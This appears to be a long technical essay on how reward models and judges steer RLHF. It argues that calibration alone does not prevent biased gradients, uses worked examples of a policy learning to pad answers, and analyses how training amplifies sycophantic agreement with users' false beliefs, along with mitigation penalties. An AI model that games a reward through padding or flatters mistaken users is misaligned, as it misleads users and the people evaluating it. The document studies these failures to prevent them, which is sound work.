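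$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]}_{\text{true gradient}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]}_{\text{judge's gradient}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(c - s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

The factor $c - s$ is the residual, so the judge's update is wrong by the average of the product of the residual and the gradient of the answer's log-probability.

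The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers. If a judge overrates every answer by 0.3, the residual is the same for every answer and adds no error to the expected gradient. Residuals bias the gradient only when they correlate with something that the weights can change. If one weight controls how often answers have a feature $f$, such as padding, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight is $f(y)$ minus its average, and the error is the covariance between the residual and $f$. An unbiased update requires this covariance to be zero for every feature that the policy can adjust.

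Calibration makes a different demand. It says that the residual averages to zero among all answers with the same score. It follows that, for any function $h$ of the score,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c - s)\, h(s)\big] = 0.$$

A calibrated judge's errors are uncorrelated with anything computed from its score, but they can still be correlated with padding, length or agreement, because the score doesn't determine these. Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right gradient. The judge that overrates everything by 0.3 is badly calibrated but gives the right gradient, while the padding judge is exactly calibrated but gives a wrong one.

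In 2000, Richard Sutton and colleagues published the condition for an unbiased update in algorithms that replace the true value of an action with a learned estimate. As *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) explains, the estimate causes no error in the gradient if its own error is orthogonal to the directions in which the policy can move, even if it is otherwise far from the truth. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) extends the proof to a wider class of training objectives.

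### An argument that calibration is enough

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *SWE-RM*. SWE-RM, a reward model for software engineering agents, reads the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a problem in a code base and returns a probability that the attempt succeeded. They argue that a reward model for reinforcement learning needs good calibration as well as the ability to pick the best attempt. They support this with training runs and a derivation in an appendix, from which they conclude that a calibrated reward model "induces no systematic bias in the expected gradient."

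The derivation has two steps. A calibrated score equals the success rate among all attempts with that score, so $s = \mathbb{E}[c \mid s]$, and the judge's gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[s\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[c \mid s]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

This step is correct. The appendix then equates the right-hand side with the true gradient, $\mathbb{E}[c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which treats each attempt's own success as interchangeable with the average success of all attempts that share its score. That would be valid if $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ depended only on the score. It depends on the attempt itself, and two attempts with the same score can pull the weights in opposite directions. The true gradient exceeds the right-hand side by

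$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(c,\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid s)\big],$$

the average covariance, among answers with the same score, between being good and pulling the weights in a given direction. Calibration puts no limit on it.

The padding judge supplies a counterexample. Let the policy's only adjustable weight be the padding logit, the logarithm of the odds that it pads an answer. Everything else about the padded answers and the plain ones stays fixed. When the policy pads half its answers, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for a padded answer and −0.5 for a plain one. The judge's average score is 0.56 for padded answers and 0.44 for plain ones, so its gradient is

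$$0.5 \times 0.56 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.44 \times 0.5 = +0.03.$$

In truth, 40 percent of the padded answers and 60 percent of the plain ones are good, so the true gradient is

$$0.5 \times 0.40 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.60 \times 0.5 = -0.05.$$

A perfectly calibrated judge trains the policy to pad more when it should pad less.

The error comes from multiplying the average pull of answers with the same score by their success rate. Of the 50 answers with a score of 0.8, 30 are padded and 20 are plain, so their average pull is +0.1. Multiplying by their success rate of 0.8 gives +0.08. But the 40 good answers in this group are split evenly between padded and plain, so their pulls cancel and the correct contribution is zero. The answers with a score of 0.2 have an average pull of −0.1, and multiplying by their success rate of 0.2 gives −0.02. But all ten good answers in this group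 are plain, so the correct contribution is −0.10. At both scores, the error is 0.08 in favor of padding.

The judge's total error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - c)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s - \mathbb{E}[c \mid s])\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(c, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid s)\big]}_{\text{errors within a score}}.$$

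Shum and colleagues treat the first part as the whole bias. Miscalibration can distort an update, as they say, and perfect calibration removes this part. Grouping loss, the variation in true probability among answers with the same score, limits the second part. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second part can't exceed the square root of the grouping loss times the root-mean-square length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. For the padding judge, that limit is about $\sqrt{0.027} \times 0.5 \approx 0.082$ and the actual error is 0.08, so nearly all of the judge's hidden error affects the padding logit. If another judge had the same grouping loss but its errors depended on something the policy can't change, its gradient would be correct.

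Miscalibration doesn't always make the gradient noisier, contrary to the claim in the same appendix. Halving all of a calibrated judge's scores makes it miscalibrated, but it also halves every term in the gradient, so the variance falls to a quarter. The signal and the standard deviation of the noise both halve, which leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged.

### Equal error rates, opposite updates

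The role of error direction is especially clear when a verifier returns only 0 or 1. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) considers a verifier that marks each of an agent's actions right or wrong. If it disagrees with a perfect verifier on a share $\bar\epsilon$ of the actions the policy takes, and the norm of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is at most $G$ for every action, then the error in the gradient is at most $G\bar\epsilon$. The error can reach this bound if all the mistakes push the gradient in the same direction.

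Rounding the padding judge's scores to 1 and 0 produces such a verifier. It is wrong on 20 percent of answers. The ten bad answers it accepts are all padded, and the ten good answers it rejects are all plain. It accepts 60 percent of padded answers and 40 percent of plain ones, so its gradient in the padding logit is +0.05. The gradient error is 0.10, which equals the limit $G\bar\epsilon = 0.5 \times 0.2$, so no verifier with this error rate could produce a larger one in this update.

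Now suppose a different verifier also errs on 20 percent of answers, but at random. It accepts 44 percent of padded answers and 56 percent of plain ones. Its gradient is −0.03, which is weaker than the true −0.05 but has the same sign. Random mistakes shrink the difference in acceptance rates between padded and plain answers without reversing it, as long as the verifier is right more than half the time.

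### Training on the padding judge and its rival

If $q$ is the share of padded answers, the gradient of the expected judge score with respect to the padding logit is $q(1-q) \times 0.12$. This is positive for any $q$ between 0 and 1, so training keeps moving the policy toward padding every answer.

| Share of answers padded | Average score | Share of answers good | Good among answers scored 0.8 | Good among answers scored 0.2 | ECE |
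|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.45 | 73% | 11% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 67% | 0% | 0.16 |

The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.56, so training appears to be working, but the share of good answers falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The judge itself hasn't changed, but it is no longer calibrated. Its calibration depended on a mixture in which underrated plain answers offset overrated padded ones, and training removes the plain answers. A calibration test on the starting policy's answers would still give an ECE of zero.

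The gradient also depends on how often the starting policy pads, through the factor $q(1-q)$. A policy that pads one answer in a hundred rarely produces the answers that the judge overrates, so its gradient is only about 0.001. The gradient is zero for a policy that never pads, because the optimizer has no padded answers to reinforce.

The rival judge gives 0.90 to every padded answer and 0.95 to every plain one. Its gradient at the start is $0.25 \times (0.90 - 0.95) = -0.0125$, so it trains the policy to pad less. Although the judge is overconfident throughout, the policy's share of good answers rises from 0.50 to 0.60 by the time it stops padding, and its average score rises from 0.925 to 0.95.

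The table below compares the two judges with the ground truth. The last two rows show the result of training to the optimum at a pressure of $\beta = 10$, with the penalty for leaving the starting model, when the policy can change only how often it pads. Training then multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{\beta \Delta}$, where the reward tilt $\Delta$ is the average score of padded answers minus that of plain ones.

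| | Ground truth | Padding judge | Rival judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial gradient in the padding logit | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.0125 |
| Error from miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| Error within a score | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Share padded at $\beta = 10$ | 12% | 77% | 38% |
| Share good at $\beta = 10$ | 58% | 45% | 52% |

The rival's gradient is only a quarter of the correct size, which slows training, but stronger optimization can usually offset this. The original version of GRPO does so automatically because it divides by the spread of scores. The rival's scores are so close together that, in large groups, this division turns its gradient into −0.5, compared with −0.1 for the ground truth and +0.1 for the padding judge. When a gradient has the wrong sign, stronger optimization only moves the policy further in the wrong direction.

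The padding judge would beat its rival on all the measures that Shum and colleagues recommend. Besides calibration and success at picking the best attempt, they use the AUC, the probability that a random good answer scores higher than a random bad one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.80 for the padding judge and 0.60 for its rival. The rival can't tell a good plain answer from a bad one, which would matter a great deal when training a policy that could learn the difference.

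### Behavior under stronger pressure

A gradient describes one small step. The penalized training objective also has an exact solution, for a policy flexible enough to give any probability to any answer. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r(y)$ is the reward, the solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\big].$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z$ so the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^\beta$.

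Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to calculate how much any behavior changes. They are interested in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their results hold for any behavior that can be measured by a bounded number $g(y)$. For padding, $g$ is 1 for padded answers and 0 for plain ones. Their first theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big).$$

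The proof subtracts the old average of $g$ from the new one. The new average is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\, e^{\beta r}]/Z$, and the old average can be written as $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]/Z$, so the difference is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ under $\pi_0$, divided by $Z$. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers.

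For a behavior that is either present or absent, the change is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the starting share of answers with the behavior, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers with and without it. As in the padding example, a policy that almost always or almost never does something changes little. For sycophancy, this means that a model that is sure of a fact, whatever the user believes, has little tendency for training to amplify.

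The second theorem covers weak pressure, where $\beta$ is small. There, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change in the behavior is approximately $\beta \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)$. If this covariance is positive on average over the prompts, training increases the behavior when $\beta$ is small enough. For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the reward tilt, so the sign of the tilt determines the direction of the change on each prompt. The padding judge's covariance is 0.03, which is also its gradient in the padding logit. At $\beta = 1$, the exact solution raises the share of padded answers from 50 to 52.9 percent, close to the approximate value of 53 percent.

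The third theorem covers best-of-N selection. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If no two answers tie, the behavior of the selected answer differs from that of a random one by

$$N \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

A top-scoring answer has a $U$ of 1 and keeps its full weight for any $N$. An answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.9 when $N$ is 2 and about 0.21 when $N$ is 16. Increasing $N$ therefore has a similar effect to increasing $\beta$, except that only the order of the scores matters.

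None of the three formulas includes ground truth. The judge's scores and the starting model's answers determine which way a behavior moves, and ground truth determines only whether that direction is good. The first two theorems describe an ideal optimum, which actual training only approximates, using a network that can't adjust each answer's probability separately. The third theorem describes best-of-N exactly.

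### Rare high scores

When optimization is stronger, the reward tilt can wrongly predict whether a behavior will increase or decrease. The exponential weight grows so quickly with score that a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every answer with a given behavior scores 1, while answers without it usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher.

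Suppose half of a policy's answers are padded, and each padded answer gets a reward of 1. Of the plain answers, 99 percent get 0 and 1 percent get 5. The average reward is 1 for padded answers and 0.05 for plain ones, so the tilt strongly favors padding. At $\beta = 0.5$, training raises the share of padded answers to about 60 percent. The share peaks near 61 percent at $\beta = 0.64$, returns to 50 percent at about $\beta = 1.05$, and falls to 3 percent at $\beta = 2$. At that point, plain answers with a reward of 5 make up most of the policy's output.

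A lemma in the same paper explains the turning point. As $\beta$ increases, the rate of change of any behavior equals its covariance with the reward under the current policy, whereas the theorems use the covariance under the starting policy. The high-scoring plain answers start as half a percent of all answers and become more common with each increase in $\beta$. Once they raise the average reward of plain answers above 1, the current tilt favors plain answers and the policy reverses direction. A tilt measured before training therefore predicts the policy's initial direction, but it needs to be measured again as the policy changes.

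The effect of best-of-N reverses in the same way as N grows. With 4 candidates, the winner in this example is padded 92 percent of the time, because a candidate with a reward of 5 rarely turns up. That falls to 61 percent with 100 candidates and under 1 percent with 1,000. Conversely, a judge that scores padded answers lower on average but gives a few of them an extreme score would reduce padding under light selection and make most outputs padded under heavy selection.

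In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how the shape of a judge's errors affects the quality of the answer it scores highest among $N$ candidates. With 64 candidates, about half the winners come from above the 99th percentile of scores, which hardly affects an average over all answers. If a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality has an upper limit, the selected answer keeps improving as $N$ grows. If the noise has heavy tails, so that extreme errors are fairly common, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and selection does no better than a random pick. If bad answers have noisier scores than good ones, even normally distributed noise can make selection worse than random. In one simulated case where quality declined as $N$ grew, the judge still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

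Few such declines occurred with real reward models. In public collections with 32 answers per prompt, all the declines were in code generation. In a test on competition mathematics problems with 256 answers each, a reward model called Tulu caused no clear decline when it was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. Declines therefore seem to be the exception for the reward models and numbers of answers tested. However, these results measure only correctness, and a feature such as length can increase while correctness holds steady.

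### What calibration guarantees

Calibration does promise something useful. Suppose that someone keeps each answer with a probability $h(s)$ that depends only on its score. The residual is uncorrelated with every function of the score, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c\, h(s)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(s)]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s\, h(s)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(s)]}.$$

The share of good answers among those kept equals their average score. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves the corresponding result for decisions in general. If a forecast is calibrated, acting as if it were the true probability is the best policy for anyone who sees only the forecast, and the payoff matches what the forecast implies. Both results are about averages, and Simeone notes that the action may be wrong in any individual case.

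If a developer keeps the answers that the padding judge scores at 0.8, 80 percent of them are good, but 60 percent are padded. The even-handed judge from the earlier comparison has the same ECE, Brier score and accuracy, and 80 percent of the answers kept using its scores are also good, but only a third are padded. Fine-tuning a model on the kept answers would teach it to pad more with the padding judge and less with the even-handed one.

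The guarantee also holds for the exact solution of the training objective if the judge is calibrated on the answers to each prompt, because the factor $e^{\beta s}$ depends only on the score. If the padding table describes the answers to every prompt, training on the padding judge at $\beta = 5$ produces a policy whose answers are 77 percent good and 59 percent padded. As $\beta$ increases, these figures approach 80 and 60 percent. Training directly on the ground truth would reduce padding toward 40 percent.

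The same judge lowered quality from 0.50 to 0.40 in the earlier case because the policy could only change how often it padded. Here the policy can also raise the probability of the specific answers, padded or plain, that the judge scores at 0.8, so it benefits from all the information about quality in the judge's scores. In this setting the padding judge trains a better policy than its rival, whose policy can never exceed 60 percent good answers. Padding increases in both the earlier case and this one, and a real network falls somewhere between them. A small model may be unable to solve a hard problem more often, whatever the reward, but it can always add filler. The harder it is to learn what makes an answer good, compared with what makes it look good, the closer training comes to the harmful case.

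The guarantee also holds only for the mix of answers used to calibrate the judge. Once the policy pads every answer, an answer scored 0.8 has a 67 percent chance of being good.

### The optimizer's curse and shared prompts

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value usually leads to disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. For example, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

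Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At that separation, the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time. The expected disappointment falls to 0.07 when the separation is three standard deviations.

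Estimates are "unbiased" here if, for a given true value, they average out to that value, and calibrated if, for a given estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. The estimates for the three worthless options are unbiased but not calibrated, since an estimate of 0.85 goes with a true value of zero. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge before choosing, which pulls extreme estimates toward the ordinary range and makes them calibrated. A decision-maker who then picks the option with the highest adjusted estimate has no reason to expect disappointment, but the adjustment does not necessarily improve the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes errors in the winner's estimated value from regret, and argues that the best correction depends on which the decision-maker wants to reduce.

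The Bayesian argument makes a calibrated judge safe for best-of-N only if each estimate is right given all the information used in the choice, including the other candidates' scores. Ordinary calibration would be enough if every candidate answered a different, randomly drawn prompt, because the other scores would give no information about that candidate. But in best-of-N, all the candidates answer the same prompt. Their scores together indicate what kind of prompt it is, and a score of 0.8 can mean different things on easy and hard prompts.

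Suppose that half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and that a judge scores 100 answers to each kind.

| Judge's score | Answers to easy prompts | Good | Answers to hard prompts | Good | All answers | All good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 | 100 | 20 |

The judge is exactly calibrated over all prompts, but on hard prompts the answers it scores at 0.8 are always wrong, perhaps because they are confident solutions that overlook the difficulty. Best-of-N produces these results if each new answer is drawn with the probabilities in the table and ties are broken at random.

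| Candidates per prompt | Average score of the winner | Share of winners that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

With 64 candidates per prompt, the winners' scores imply that 80 percent are good, but only 44 percent are, which is worse than choosing at random. The calibration check counts every answer once, so 90 of the 100 answers with a score of 0.8 come from easy prompts. Best-of-N instead takes one winner from each prompt. As $N$ grows, almost every hard prompt yields at least one answer with a score of 0.8, and half the winners come from hard prompts, where answers with that score are always bad.

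The mismatch arises because calibration is measured across prompts, while best-of-N compares scores within one prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding the same number to every score on a prompt leaves the best-of-N choice unchanged but can change choices that pool answers from different prompts. A judge can even be calibrated and informative without helping best-of-N at all. If it gave 0.82 to every answer to an easy prompt and 0.18 to every answer to a hard one, it would be exactly calibrated in this example and have a much better Brier score than a constant forecast, but all the candidates for any one prompt would tie.

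The guarantee holds again if the judge is calibrated separately on each prompt and the candidates are independent draws from the same policy. Testing calibration on each prompt requires several labeled answers per prompt. A test set with only one per prompt can't reveal the problem unless someone already knows which prompts are hard.

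## Judges calibrated to people whose preferences lean

The padding judge steers a policy the wrong way because it overrates padded answers. A reward model can also steer a policy the wrong way, even when it predicts human choices perfectly. It learns from those choices, so if people choose the worse answer too often, it rewards the worse answer too.

Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can, which is false. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. A reward model that gives the agreeing answer a 60 percent chance of winning is perfectly calibrated. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that chance corresponds to a reward lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If a fifth of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, and all of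 them have this lead, training to the optimum at $\beta = 5$ raises that share to 66 percent.

Stricter calibration tests don't catch the problem if they still use human choice as the outcome. The reward model predicts a 60 percent chance that a person prefers the agreeing answer, which is the true chance, so it has no grouping loss. Testing agreeing answers separately, as in multicalibration, also reveals no error, because the model correctly predicts how often they win. The error appears only when the outcome is correctness, since the agreeing answer is never correct.

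### From comparisons to reward tilt

Shapira and colleagues work out which comparisons produce the tilt. When a user states a false belief in a prompt, the starting policy's answers either agree with the user or correct them. Comparing two agreeing answers shows which one people like better, but only comparing an agreeing answer with a correcting one shows whether people prefer agreement to correction.

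Let $P(a \succ c)$ be the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer $a$ to the correcting answer $c$. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that agreement wins,

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\log \frac{P(a \succ c)}{1 - P(a \succ c)}\right],$$

where $a$ and $c$ are independent draws from the starting policy's agreeing and correcting answers.

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices exactly, a reward model with enough data and capacity reproduces every $P(a \succ c)$. Each log-odds then equals the difference in reward, $r(a) - r(c)$, so $B$ equals the reward tilt, which is the average of these differences over all mixed pairs. By the covariance theorem for weak pressure, a positive $B$ means a small amount of optimization increases agreement.

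This lean is toward whatever the user believes, so $B$ can be positive whichever side of a dispute the user asserts. Balancing a dataset between the two sides therefore doesn't remove the lean.

Real preferences don't follow the formula exactly, and then $B$ and the tilt can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers and inconsistent preferences among them, in which $B$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07. They also prove a limit on the discrepancy. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the tilt is at least

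$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

When probabilities are between 10 and 90 percent, an average error of 2 percentage points can reduce the tilt by at most 0.22. A 60 percent preference for agreement has a $B$ of 0.41, so the tilt would still be positive. An average error of 4 points could erase it.

### Why a majority for agreement isn't sufficient

Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer nine in ten of the agreeing answers to any correction, but that the remaining tenth are so bad, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous, that 99 percent of people prefer the correction. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons. The tilt is nevertheless

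$$B = 0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09.$$

Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible however large the majority for agreement, short of unanimity.

The reversal offers little protection in practice, because the tilt determines the direction of change only under weak pressure. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user. As $\beta$ increases, that share falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the exact solution of the training objective before it starts to rise. It returns to 50 percent by about $\beta = 0.1$, then reaches 57 percent at $\beta = 1$ and 87 percent at $\beta = 5$. Training quickly eliminates the terrible agreeing answers, and people mildly prefer the remaining ones to a correction. The penalty weight in Anthropic's early runs corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1,000. A majority preference for agreement can therefore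 predict the result of heavy training better than the sign of $B$.

### Tilts in public reward models

To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from the user to factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure, and in others the user replies to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

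On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected them. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, from the smallest to the largest. A policy trained on these models would therefore learn to agree with a substantial minority of mistaken users.

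The different instructions may also have produced different styles. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. Some prompts contain little to correct. One of the three prompts they picked at random to illustrate the scores asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of selection. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, had a separate policy answer them, and applied best-of-N. As $N$ grew, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user's mistake rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. The same policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so the test supports the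 link from tilt to behavior, but it doesn't establish that human labels caused the tilt.

Some of a judge's bias may not come from human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on features that often mislead judges. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. A reward model can therefore favor a feature that people on the whole slightly dislike, and better calibration to human choices would help in that case.

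### How far human labels lean

In experiments, users tend to like agreement. In both a hypothetical and a live-conversation study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that the AI they had chosen gave the most useful advice.

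People like flattery only up to a point, however. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which tested responses ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, ratings of trust and competence were highest for neutral or moderately affirming responses. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary assistant had the highest average satisfaction, 4.41 out of 5, while one designed to be objective averaged 3.76. A reward model trained on these ratings would penalize blunt correction more than it rewarded gushing praise.

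*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this lean in three datasets of human comparisons. The comparisons in HH-RLHF come from Anthropic's crowdworkers, those in Chatbot Arena from users of a public website who vote on answers from anonymous models, and those in Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how strongly each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid.

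| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

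Leaving out ties, people chose the more validating answer 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, because an answer should validate a user who is right. But on invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored validation, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored answers without it.

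These results weaken the explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people always reward it. They also suggest that where most users' claims are valid, people may reward validation for good reasons, but a reward model may still learn a general link between agreement and reward and apply it to false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train models on the datasets to test it. The gaps also don't isolate validation from other differences between two answers, which in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models.

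Raters might favor agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because the rater then holds the user's belief. Chatbot Arena collects labels this way, and its large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

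Using AI feedback instead of human choices doesn't guarantee a better target. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model used Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, to choose between answers. A reward model fitted to these choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Instructions can also introduce a lean by themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and the rubric for supportiveness penalized challenges to the user's position. They then selected 20 values likely to have this effect. For each value, they trained one small model on a rubric that emphasized it and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model trained to emphasize the value agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 cases, by an average of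 3 percentage points. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasizing the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the lean from the labels, they can try to offset it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the user's false belief:

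$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy, here over agreeing and correcting answers respectively. Without the penalty, training would multiply the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. The penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0/m_1$, which cancels the increase. The penalty is zero when training alone would reduce agreement.

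In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is 0.41 at any pressure, exactly the lead that agreeing answers had. In the example with a few terrible answers, $\lambda$ is zero under the weakest pressure, 0.30 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.38 at $\beta = 5$, so a penalty set for one pressure may be too small for another. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. It keeps that policy's relative odds between any two agreeing answers and between any two correcting answers, so it can still learn from the reward model which corrections are clear and which are rude.

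The penalty prevents an increase in agreement with false beliefs but doesn't repair the starting model, so a policy that agreed with a fifth of mistaken users would continue to do so. The penalty also requires a way to recognize both false beliefs and agreement with them, which is hard when an answer only hints at agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty but don't test it. They point to an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but no one has measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of training's benefits.

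### Matching the full range of preferences

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of preference labels. Developers usually train a language-model judge to predict a single winner for each pair of answers, which treats a 51 percent majority like a unanimous one. Li, Li and colleagues instead trained judges to state the share of a population that would prefer each answer. They fine-tuned one judge on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each, and trained another by reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons with one label each, using 1 minus the Brier penalty as the reward. Because the Brier score is proper, the second judge's expected reward is highest when it states the true share, even though it sees only one vote per comparison.

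The reinforcement learning method with the Brier reward worked best overall. The table compares it with simply asking the untrained model for a probability.

| | Gemma-2-9B, untrained | Gemma-2-9B, trained | Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | Qwen-2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error against the share of votes | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.089 |
| ECE | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.185 | 0.102 |
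| Same winner after swapping the answers | 73% | 89% | 50% | 90% |

Most of the gains from training were larger than those from adjusting the untrained judges' scores afterward, although one adjustment gave Gemma a slightly lower ECE (0.083) than training did. In a separate test, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 73 percent of comparisons, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4.

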